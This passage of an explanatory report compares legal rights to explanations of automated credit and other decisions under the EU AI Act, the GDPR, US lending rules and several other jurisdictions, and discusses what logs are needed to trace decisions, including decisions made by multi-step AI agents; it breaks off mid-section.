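The Commission left individual rights out of its original proposal for the AI Act. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most bad decisions, and existing law to deal with the rest. Negotiators later added the right to an explanation. The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of this right, which appears in *Article 86* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's online edition of the Act.

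The right belongs to any affected person subject to a decision that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain AI systems. Its main advantage over the GDPR is that the decision need not be based "solely" on that output. A bank employee who considers a score along with other evidence is still deciding on the basis of the score. Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya reproduce beside the article, is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. The article is the binding text, but in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the CJEU relied on a recital, and a bank could ask it to rely on this one too.

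The right in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes credit scoring, recruitment, education, access to public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. It also includes critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water and electricity, but Article 86 excludes this category. The right doesn't cover AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, because Annex III doesn't list it.

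A listed system is also exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and AlgoSoc warns that they may use this discretion to avoid the rules. Credit-scoring systems cannot qualify because they profile people, and the Act always treats listed systems that do so as high-risk.

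The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, calls this harm test unusually favourable to claimants because it depends on what the person believes. The effects must still be significant, so someone who dislikes a trivial decision has no right to an explanation.

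The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". There are two very different views of how much this covers. Mahale reads the words closely and finds no duty to explain how the system produced its output. On this reading, a bank must tell a loan applicant that it used a score and on what grounds it refused the loan, but not what went into the score. The provider, which knows the most about the model, does not owe the applicant any explanation.

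In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for far more, including the purpose of the system, the data used and how the system reached the outcome. BEUC argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so that an explanation has to enable people to exercise their other rights, including the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. To complain, people would need to learn whether a human had effectively overseen the system and whether the data were sound.

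BEUC is persuasive on the purpose of the right, since the Act's preamble says that explanations should give people a basis for exercising their rights. But the GDPR requires information about the "logic involved", and Article 86 does not use that phrase. A court could take a middle position based on how much the score mattered. If a bank refused a loan only because the score was too low, the score is the main element of the decision, and an explanation that omits what lowered it is hardly meaningful. If the score was one of several considerations, a brief account of its role may be enough.

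Article 86 has two further limits. EU or national law can exclude or restrict the right for particular uses, and the right applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not provide it elsewhere. BEUC takes the second limit to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. The GDPR would then cover fully automated refusals, and Article 86 would cover decisions in which a person played a real part and decisions made without personal data. AlgoSoc gives the example of software that optimises employees' work using non-personal data.

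### Can anyone use Article 86 before December 2027?

The Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027, but didn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. A&O Shearman explain that every provision that was neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Mahale concludes that the right to an explanation has applied since that day.

If that is correct, then for 16 months people can demand an explanation, but nobody has a duty under the Act to keep the logs and technical documentation that could support it or prove it wrong. Before the delay, AlgoSoc had suggested that asking a national court for those documents might be easier than relying on Article 86, but that option is delayed too. Deployers also do not yet have to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them, so many would not know that they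 could ask for an explanation.

There is also a good argument that the right itself is postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the postponed provisions include the classification rules, which make the uses listed in Annex III high-risk systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also describes the provisions that define the high-risk framework as postponed. Neither source discusses Article 86, but if no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, the right cannot apply to any system before then.

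Supporters of an immediate right can reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which explicitly names credit scoring, so people can identify a credit-scoring system without the classification rules. The legislators also chose which parts of the Act to postpone, and they could have included Article 86 but did not.

The exemption for systems that reach the market before December 2027 is a more serious obstacle. In the 2024 text it covers the "operators" of such systems, and Osborne Clarke's consolidated text confirms that deployers are operators. If a credit scorer that a bank uses today doesn't yet count as high-risk, Article 86 does not cover it, and if it does count, the exemption seems to free the bank from Article 86 along with the rest of the Act. Read literally, the exemption would still apply after December 2027 for as long as the scorer's design stayed the same.

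An applicant's lawyer could argue that the exemption exists to spare companies from redesigning finished products, and that a bank can explain a decision without redesigning anything. The CJEU was receptive to this kind of reasoning in SCHUFA, where it rejected a narrow interpretation because that reading would have left people unprotected. Still, the wording favours the view that hardly anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. It would be safer for a bank to answer requests anyway, since a letter costs little.

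When the right becomes usable, people may not have to enforce it alone. A&O Shearman notes that the AI Act is now on the list of laws that consumer organisations can enforce through collective actions. This partly answers Edwards and Veale's objection that individuals lack the means to pursue such claims.

### What the refused applicant should receive

The explanation an applicant can demand depends on whether software or a loan officer refused the loan. If the lender's software rejects every score below 650, the applicant can rely on the GDPR. If a loan officer weighed the applicant's score of 600 against payslips and an interview, the decision was probably not fully automated, and the applicant would have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act once it applies.

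| Content of the answer | Automatic refusal (GDPR) | Refusal by a loan officer (Article 86) |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's data behind the score | Required | Not mentioned, but the applicant can request their personal data under the GDPR |
| How these data led to a score of 600 | Required, in plain language | Disputed: BEUC says yes, Mahale says no |
| What different data would have changed | One acceptable way to explain the score | Not mentioned |
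| How the lender used the score | Required, as part of the procedure | Required |
| The officer's own reasons | There are none | Required, if they were main elements of the decision |
| The full formula | Not sufficient as an explanation | Not mentioned |

When a lender refuses an application automatically, a good letter would say that the lender considered the applicant's debt, missed payments and time in the job, and that it refuses anyone who scores below 650. The letter would name the factors that lowered the score most and say, for example, whether the applicant would have reached 650 without the missed payments. It should also tell the applicant how to have a person review the case. If debt and missed payments caused nearly all of the shortfall, a letter that gave the short time in the job as the reason would breach the GDPR, even if it were clearly written.

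If a loan officer refused an application, the letter would say that the officer saw an AI-generated score of 600, how much the score counted and what else led to the refusal. An officer who found the payslips unconvincing would have to say so. The lender could not write that "the system" had turned the applicant down, because that would misstate the AI system's role.

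## What must people be told about automated decisions outside the EU?

In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan has to give the applicant its main reasons, or offer to, whether software or a loan officer made the decision. Congress added this duty in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law that bans discrimination in lending. Newer laws in Colorado, California and several other countries, like the EU's, apply only when automation plays a part in the decision. They differ widely in how much people must be told.

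### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the detailed rules in Regulation B. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either give specific reasons or say that the applicant has 60 days to ask for them.

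Under the regulation, a lender must include the principal reasons for its refusal. It can't simply give the common explanations that the decision followed internal policies or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Telling applicants that their score was too low only restates the refusal. It doesn't help them spot an error in the data or improve their chances next time, which are two purposes of the notice. The third is to help prevent and expose discrimination.

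The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons a lender gives to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

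The interpretation also covers decisions that combine a score with human judgement. In EU law, some of these fall under the GDPR and others under Article 86 of the AI Act. The reasons given must come from the stage at which the application failed. If the score was borderline and a loan officer then refused the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

These notices can be very short because a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough. An applicant who reads "number of accounts" may not know whether they had too many or too few. Under the GDPR, the CJEU also requires an explanation of how the person's data led to the result. But an American applicant gets the notice within weeks, even if they don't know that an algorithm was involved.

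### How a lender derives reasons from a score

The CFPB describes two acceptable ways to pick the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

Suppose the lender from the earlier example uses a simple scorecard, which awards points for three factors and adds them up:

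| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 175 | 200 | 215 |
| Missed payments | 280 | 300 | 330 |
| Time in the job | 145 | 150 | 155 |
| Total | 600 | 650 | 700 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 25 points on debt, 20 on missed payments and 5 on time in the job. Compared with all applicants, the applicant lost 40, 50 and 10 points on the same factors. Debt is the biggest problem by the first method and missed payments by the second.

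The difference is harmless here because a sensible lender would name both factors either way. But with 20 factors and room for only four reasons, the choice of comparison group could change which factors the applicant is told about. So there can be more than one correct list of principal reasons, even for a fully readable model.

A deep network doesn't assign separate points to debt or missed payments, so the lender cannot do this subtraction. The lender instead needs a feature attribution method, which divides the shortfall among the inputs after the network has produced a score. The CFPB accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two standard ones. This is hard to check for a network because the standard methods require separate points for each input.

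A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender relies on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. These factors explain the score rather than the refusal, so the CFPB doesn't accept them as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires.

### The withdrawn circulars on complex models

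In May 2022 the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders must still give specific reasons when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone must therefore find out or use a different model.

A second circular, 2023-03, covered the checklist of common reasons on the bureau's sample form. Some lenders feed their models data that an applicant wouldn't expect, such as where they shop. In the official text, the CFPB (2024) warned these lenders not to just tick the closest reason. If a model refused someone because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future income. A lender that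 cut a customer's credit limit because of their purchases could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to name the type of shop or goods.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* (2026). The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were statements of policy and created no legal duties of their own. The duty to give specific and principal reasons is in the regulation, as is the rule against ticking the closest box, which the second circular quoted from an appendix. The accuracy requirement is in the official interpretation. Neither text contains an exception for complex models.

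Lenders no longer have the worked examples, and one could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for a refusal based on profession. That argument would be weak, because the regulation still requires the lender to state the factor it actually used.

Enforcement has changed more. Morgan Lewis reports that the bureau has dropped most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general can still bring cases, and applicants can sue under ECOA.

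In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of which concerns notices. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, confirm that the amendments did not change the duty to give reasons.

The most important change, in force since 21 July 2026, removed the "effects test". Under this test, a lender could be liable for using a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantaged one group much more than others, unless the criterion met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. The bureau now holds that ECOA does not cover such cases unless the lender deliberately used the criterion as a stand-in for a characteristic such as race. The consumer-law organisation NCLC objects that this reverses 50 years of consistent practice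 by Congress, courts and regulators.

This makes the notices less useful for exposing discrimination. An applicant may learn that the age of their car counted against them, and a researcher may show that this factor mostly excludes one ethnic group. Under the amended regulation, those findings would no longer be enough to support a discrimination claim without evidence of intent. Cooley points out that state fair-lending laws and the federal Fair Housing Act may still allow claims without such evidence.

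### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, but it never took effect. Its start date moved from February to June 2026 amid a lawsuit and criticism from industry, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement law on 14 May.

Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly requires notices and gives people some rights after a bad outcome. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but in late November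 lawyers were still preparing for the January date.

The law covers decisions about lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. It applies even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the system's output "materially influences" the outcome, meaning that it affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. It would normally cover a loan decision in which an officer weighs a credit score against payslips.

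The deployer has to provide information at two points:

- Before using the system, it must give a clear notice that it does so. A prominent public notice, such as a link near the application form, is sufficient.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain the person's rights and how to request more details, such as the system's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of personal data it used.

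Neither notice has to say why the system produced its output. A rejected tenant might learn that a screening score played a large part in the decision, which company made the software and that the software used court records, but not what lowered the score. This resembles Mahale's narrow reading of Article 86. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying what companies disclose after an adverse decision. The rules may include standards for describing the system's role.

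People can also request a human review of an adverse decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence and not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, so the company has to be able to identify these factors for its own staff, though it doesn't have to tell the person affected. That person can have wrong data corrected, but not the score itself.

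A lender can use its federal credit notice to comply with Colorado's law only if the notice also includes what Colorado requires. A refused borrower should get one letter that gives the principal reasons for the refusal, as required by federal law, and the system's role in it, as required by state law. A rejected rental or job applicant may be told only the system's role.

The Colorado law protects trade secrets more strongly than EU law does. A company may withhold them if it tells the person it has done so, whereas the CJEU requires the company to submit the disputed information to an authority or court. Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

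The details were still in dispute in the autumn. The attorney general's office published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the duties under them begin (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, wanted stronger rules.

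### California

California's rules on automated decision-making also bind companies from 1 January 2027. They were issued under the state's consumer privacy law and apply only to businesses above a certain size or with a large trade in data. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year. Colorado's law has no such threshold and also covers nonprofits.

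California's rules apply much more narrowly. They cover only systems that replace human decision-making, so they don't apply if a human is properly involved. That person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer who signs every refusal without reading the file doesn't meet this test. Involving a person in this way may be good for applicants, but it also means the company doesn't have to explain anything under these rules.

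Companies within the rules have to disclose more than in Colorado. At or before the point where they collect the data, they must tell people:

- which categories of personal information affect the output;
- what kind of output the system produces and how the business uses it;
- what part humans play in the decision;
- how the business would decide about someone who opts out.

If someone asks, a business must also explain how the system processed their data to produce the output, including the system's parameters, and how the business used that output. This is close to the information about the logic involved that the GDPR requires. The business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. It doesn't have to offer either for some systems that only assess suitability for a job or a place on a course, if those systems work and don't unlawfully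 discriminate.

The rules list lending as a covered field, but they will help few bank customers because California's privacy law exempts personal information that falls under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That act covers most of what a bank collects from loan applicants. Tenants and employees are more likely to benefit.

### Five other countries

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions on most legal grounds, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them respond, contest the decision and involve a human. The UK also kept the right to information about the logic involved, but its courts do not have to follow the CJEU's 2025 judgment on what that information must contain.

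Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments but not to banks. It covers systems that help officials make decisions as well as those that make decisions on their own. Departments must explain how and why they reached a decision, with more detail for decisions that have a greater impact. The directive sets four impact levels, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest.

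Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests. They can also refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain.

Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of fully automated decisions, including credit decisions. They can also request clear information about the criteria and procedures behind those decisions. The original text of Article 20 required a human reviewer, but Brazil dropped that requirement in 2019, so a company may use another algorithm for the review. If a company refuses the information on grounds of trade secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

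South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers "high-impact" systems, including those for loan screening and recruitment. Their operators must plan how to explain the result and the main criteria behind it.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Reasons or logic | Human review | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refusal of credit or a similar adverse action, automated or not | Principal reasons | No | Federal agencies, states, applicants in court |
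| Colorado (from January 2027) | Adverse decision that a system materially influenced | The system's role | Yes, if commercially reasonable | Attorney general only |
| California (from January 2027) | Significant decision without human involvement | Logic, on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| UK | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; logic | Yes | Data protection regulator, courts |
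| Canada (federal government) | Administrative decision that a system makes or supports | How and why, in more detail at higher impact | Human decides at the two highest impact levels | Treasury Board |
| China | Automated decision with a major effect | Explanation, on request | Right to refuse a solely automated decision | Cyberspace regulator and other authorities, courts |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Criteria and procedures, on request | Review, not necessarily by a human | Data protection authority, courts |
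| South Korea | Use of a high-impact system | Result and main criteria, where technically feasible | Human oversight of the system | Science ministry |

Colorado's duty to inform people applies whenever a system influences a decision, but it requires little explanation of the system's logic. California and the UK require more explanation, but only if no human was meaningfully involved. US credit law avoids this trade-off because its duty applies when credit is refused, whatever technology the lender uses. A lender therefore cannot avoid the duty by adding a loan officer or calling its model an aid.

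Under South Korea's law, operators must provide an explanation only as far as it is technically feasible, so a company that chose a deep network could argue that no better explanation exists. American lenders have no such defence under Regulation B, and the CJEU rejected a similar one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

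## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced afterwards?

Suppose the refused loan applicant complains a year later. To check whether the lender's model treated the application properly, an investigator needs to know how the developer made the model: where the training data came from, how the versions differ and how the model performed in tests. The investigator also needs to know what data the model received in this case, what score it gave and what the lender did with that score.

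The EU AI Act has separate requirements for these two kinds of record, which it calls technical documentation and logs. For credit scoring, both requirements have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

### How the system was made

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider must write the technical documentation before a high-risk system reaches the market and keep it up to date. The documentation is for authorities and outside assessors, who use it to check that the system complies with the Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what it must contain. For a credit-scoring model, this includes:

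- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions;
- what the developers designed the model to optimise, what they assumed about applicants and which trade-offs they accepted in order to comply;
- where the training data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the test data, the accuracy for particular groups of people, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed;
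- the changes the provider has made over the system's lifetime.

The European expert group had only advised developers to document such trade-offs, but the annex makes this compulsory. An auditor could also learn from the file that the provider trained the model only on loans to salaried employees, and then examine closely how it scores freelancers.

However, the annex requires only a general description of the training data. Nobody could use such a description to train the same model again, or to test whether a batch of mislabelled loans had lowered some people's scores. According to Mahale, the authorities that supervise the market can demand access to the data sets. But the data sets are not on the Act's list of documents that providers must keep, so a provider may already have deleted them.

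Engineers can avoid this problem by recording lineage, the chain of data and training runs that led to a model. A technical guide by aai-institute suggests giving each data set and each run of the development process a unique ID. By storing these IDs with the model version, the lender can trace a score of 600 back to the data behind it. If it later discovers that one import recorded repaid loans as defaults, it can find every model trained on that import and every applicant those models scored.

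Small and medium-sized companies may provide the documentation on a simplified form, as may somewhat larger ones since the July 2026 amendments. The Commission had not yet produced this form as of September 2026.

### What the system did in a given case

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must give a level of "traceability" that suits the system's purpose. They must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system's operation. The article doesn't mention explaining a decision to the person it affects.

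The Act never defines traceability, and Mahale finds the word only once in its provisions on documentation and record-keeping. The Act sets minimum log contents for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring. A lender could log crashes, unusual inputs and the average score each week, and argue that this is enough for monitoring, even though the lender could not use those logs to reconstruct any individual applicant's score.

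The two kinds of record must be kept for very different periods. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. Providers must keep logs for at least six months under Article 19, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and deployers must do the same under the European Commission's *Article 26*. The system's purpose may require a longer period, and other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can also change it. Banks keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires, but Mahale notes that those records were not designed for finding the cause of an output.

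Legal disputes can last much longer than six months. CK, the Austrian phone customer, was still trying to enforce her judgment more than five years after she won it. A lender that deleted its logs after six months would have none to show a court in such a case, or an applicant who complained after a year.

Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control". If the lender uses a model that runs on a vendor's servers, the lender may hold the application and the score while the vendor holds the model version and the intermediate numbers. Each has to keep only its own part of the record. A third company that supplied the applicant's debt figure has no duty under these articles unless it is also a provider or deployer.

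Authorities can demand the logs a provider controls, but the provider decides beforehand how detailed they are. After a serious incident, such as serious harm to someone's health, the provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Mahale calls this the closest the Act comes to a requirement to identify which part of a system caused an outcome. He says the duty starts on 2 August 2026, although the doubt about Article 86 seems to apply here too. The Act doesn't specify which records the investigation should use.

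### What the logging standards add

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. In June 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write one on logging. Mahale found that the request's specification for this standard is two sentences long and only requires it to cover everything in Article 12. The request therefore adds no detail to the Act about what a log must contain.

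Drafters are working on an international standard for logging events in AI systems generally, ISO/IEC 24970, and a European standard that connects such logging to the Act, prEN 18229-1. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the first had reached its final draft and the second had gone out for comment, a period that ended on 20 August. CEN, one of the European standards bodies, lists publication dates in May and June 2027, which would leave companies about six months before the high-risk duties start. Mahale found no standard under the Act in the EU's Official Journal as of September, so no provider could yet gain a presumption of compliance by following one.

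The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12, which the Act itself does not. It is the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. The account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is narrower than the expert group's idea, which was meant to help people find out why a decision was wrong. A log could meet the draft's definition by showing that the lender used the approved model on an ordinary loan application, without showing how the model arrived at 600.

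The draft makes the amount of logging depend on the harm a system could do. Providers must identify hazardous situations and use them to determine which level of traceability they need. If the harm would be irreversible, they must keep logs until people can identify and attribute it. A lender can reasonably call the refusal of a car loan reversible because it can grant the loan later, but this is less reasonable for a mortgage if someone else has bought the house in the meantime.

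The events to log include possible substantial modifications and whatever the provider and deployer need for their monitoring. An event can be a change in the inputs, in the accuracy of the predictions or in the quality of the data. It can also be the absence of an expected change, such as a missing monthly update from a credit agency.

The international standard is more practical. In the 2025 draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, a log entry can record the time, the component that generated it, the type and severity of the event, and the actual data, such as inputs and outputs. A user's request, a software error, an unusual input, a suspected attack or an intervention by a human overseer can trigger an entry, as can automated checks for bias or drift (a gradual change in the data or in how well the model fits them). VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association,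 includes error details, how the system handled the error, timestamps and component identifiers among the information to log, with user IDs where privacy permits.

These lists are sensible for finding faults, but a loan is often refused after the model has scored an ordinary application normally, with no error, attack or drift. Under the draft, providers are to select events according to risk and justify their criteria in the technical documentation, so whether every refusal is recorded depends largely on whether the provider considers each one a risk worth recording.

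### A log for the refused loan

To make the refusal traceable a year later, the lender would need to keep roughly the following:

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Application number and time of scoring | The investigator may examine the wrong applicant or apply the wrong month's rules |
| Inputs exactly as the model received them, with their source and date | The applicant's debt and payment records have changed, so the rerun scores a different situation |
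| Version of the code that prepared the inputs | The same job history may reach the model as a different number |
| Model version and a stored copy of the model | The lender can only rerun its current model |
| Software and hardware versions | Nobody can explain small numerical differences, which matter close to the pass mark |
| Exact score | The investigator has nothing to compare the rerun with |
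| Pass mark and other lending rules in force | Nobody can tell whether a score of 600 should have led to a refusal |
| Who handled the case, what they saw and what they did | It is unclear whether a person decided, and so whether the GDPR or Article 86 applies |
| The explanation sent and the method behind it | Nobody can check whether the stated reasons came from the calculation |

With all of this, an engineer can load the archived model, enter the stored inputs and get 600 again. If the lender kept everything except the model, which it has since retrained, the new model might give 630 for the same inputs. The lender couldn't then tell whether the 30-point difference came from the retraining or from a mistake in the original calculation.

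Missing inputs can be worse because a wrong result may look convincing. If the applicant has paid off some debt since the refusal, a rerun with today's data might give a score of 655, above the pass mark of 650. The investigator could then wrongly conclude that the lender should have approved the loan.

A rerun can also test an explanation. If the lender told the applicant that the score would reach 650 with no missed payments, the engineer can check this by setting the missed payments to zero and rerunning the model with everything else unchanged. The CJEU suggested that an explanation of this kind may be enough for a credit profile, and it is hard to see how a court could check one without the original model and inputs.

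But a rerun can't show that the inputs were correct. If a credit agency had mixed up two people and reported someone else's missed payments, the archived model would return 600 every time. The log should therefore record where each figure came from, so that the applicant can use bank statements to dispute the incorrect entry with the company that supplied it.

### Privacy and confidentiality

A log like this contains details of someone's debts, income and employment. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, which conflicts with storing everything in case of a dispute. A large archive of applicants' finances is also an attractive target for thieves.

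The international draft addresses this but doesn't resolve it. It lets organisations limit what they log for privacy reasons, as long as they explain the limits in the technical documentation. It also includes de-identification, which removes the link between the data and the person. De-identified logs are still useful for studying how a model behaves across thousands of applicants, but if an applicant asks about a particular refusal, nobody can find the record.

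The lender could replace names with codes and store the list matching codes to names in a separate place, under tighter access. It could also use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a record. Any change to the record changes the fingerprint, so an auditor can recalculate it from the stored record to check that nobody has edited the file. One of Mahale's proposed requirements allows providers to log hashes as long as they can still retrieve the content. A hash doesn't replace the data, because nobody can recover an applicant's debt from it.

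Mahale would keep logs for as long as the technical documentation, up to ten years, but has not analysed how this fits with the GDPR's limits on storage. Keeping every applicant's financial details for a decade seems hard to justify when few will ever complain. It would make more sense to keep the full record until the deadline for bringing a legal claim has passed, and longer only if there is a dispute. Data protection would be a poor reason to delete the record after six months, since the applicant would be the one who needs it.

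The lender also has commercial reasons to restrict access, since a competitor with enough pairs of inputs and scores could imitate the model. According to VDE, the international draft requires rules about who may read, write or delete logs. It lets third parties access the logs if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage, confidentiality and deletion. An independent auditor could then check the lender's refusals without the logs becoming public.

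### Why agents are harder to trace

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps and decides along the way what to do next. A lender's agent might look up the lending policy, request data from a credit agency, call the scoring model, pass the payslips to another agent and then recommend refusing the loan. The outcome can depend on any of these steps.

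The Act's provisions on documentation and logging don't mention agents. Annex IV requires a description of how software components feed into each other, but Mahale points out that this describes the general design and doesn't record which components influenced each other in a particular case.

Even a complete transcript may not show which step caused the refusal. It records what the agent retrieved, which tools it called and what it wrote, in order. But saying that a step caused the refusal means that the outcome would have been different if that step had gone differently, and a transcript contains only what did happen. The policy lookup may fill three pages without having affected the outcome, while one wrong figure from the credit agency decided it.

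The obvious test is to change one step and rerun the rest. But language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the later steps may turn out differently even if the changed step has no influence on them. Mahale built an artificial chain of four steps to show how this can mislead an investigator. Each step produces a 0 or a 1:

1. An idle step tosses a coin, and nothing depends on the result.
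2. A retrieval step tosses a coin.
3. Another idle step tosses a coin, again with no influence on anything.
4. An execution step copies the retrieval's result nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is the average of the retrieval and execution results:

outcome = ½ × retrieval + ½ × execution

In the run that the investigator wants to explain, both results were 1, so the outcome was 1. The investigator redraws the result of one step, reruns the steps after it and averages the outcome over all the possibilities. The effect of the step is that average minus the actual outcome of 1.

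The results depend on what happens to the randomness in the later steps:

| Redrawn step | Effect if later steps draw new random numbers | Effect if later steps reuse the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Execution | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Redrawing the first idle step with new random numbers also redraws the retrieval's coin toss. The outcome then averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the actual result. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect, so the idle step looks as important as the decisive one. Mahale proved that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so more reruns would not help distinguish the steps.

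If the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the retrieval comes up 1 again whatever the first idle step does. The outcome stays at 1, so the idle step is correctly given an effect of 0. Redrawing the retrieval still lowers the average outcome by 0.50.

This second method is also flawed, because it can hide the retrieval's effect. In 9.7% of 20,000 simulated runs, the execution step's random number made it do the opposite of the retrieval. If an investigator reuses that number, changing the retrieval from 1 to 0 changes the execution from 0 to 1. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval seems to have no effect.

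An investigator can uncover the cancellation by changing the retrieval while holding the execution step to its original result. The outcome then changes by 0.25 on average, so the retrieval does affect it. The exact zero occurs only because both steps count equally towards the outcome, but the effect would still look misleadingly small if they counted almost equally. A real agent could behave like this if a retrieved document supported approving a loan and also caused a later check to raise a warning.

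More than one step can also reasonably be held responsible. Mahale's method picks the step whose own result made the most difference. He compared it with a rule by Jaineet Shah, which picks the last step that still had a measurable effect, after which the outcome was settled. In 60 runs, Shah's rule always picked the execution step, while Mahale's method picked the retrieval step in 52. A lender that blames one step should say which definition of responsibility it is using.

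These findings all come from a tiny invented chain. Mahale planned to test whether the records companies keep can identify the decisive steps in a real regulated system, but had no such system to use. The work therefore doesn't show how often real agents would mislead an investigator in these ways. It shows that a transcript and the ability to rerun an agent are not always enough to trace a decision.

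### What to record for an agent

Mahale proposes twelve requirements. The most basic ones cover what is needed to reconstruct the sequence of steps: a case identifier, each step's number, type, inputs and outputs, and which earlier step it drew on. The lender must also record the rule that turned the results into a decision. Mahale says most existing monitoring tools for agents already capture the sequence.

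To test which step caused the outcome, an investigator needs more:

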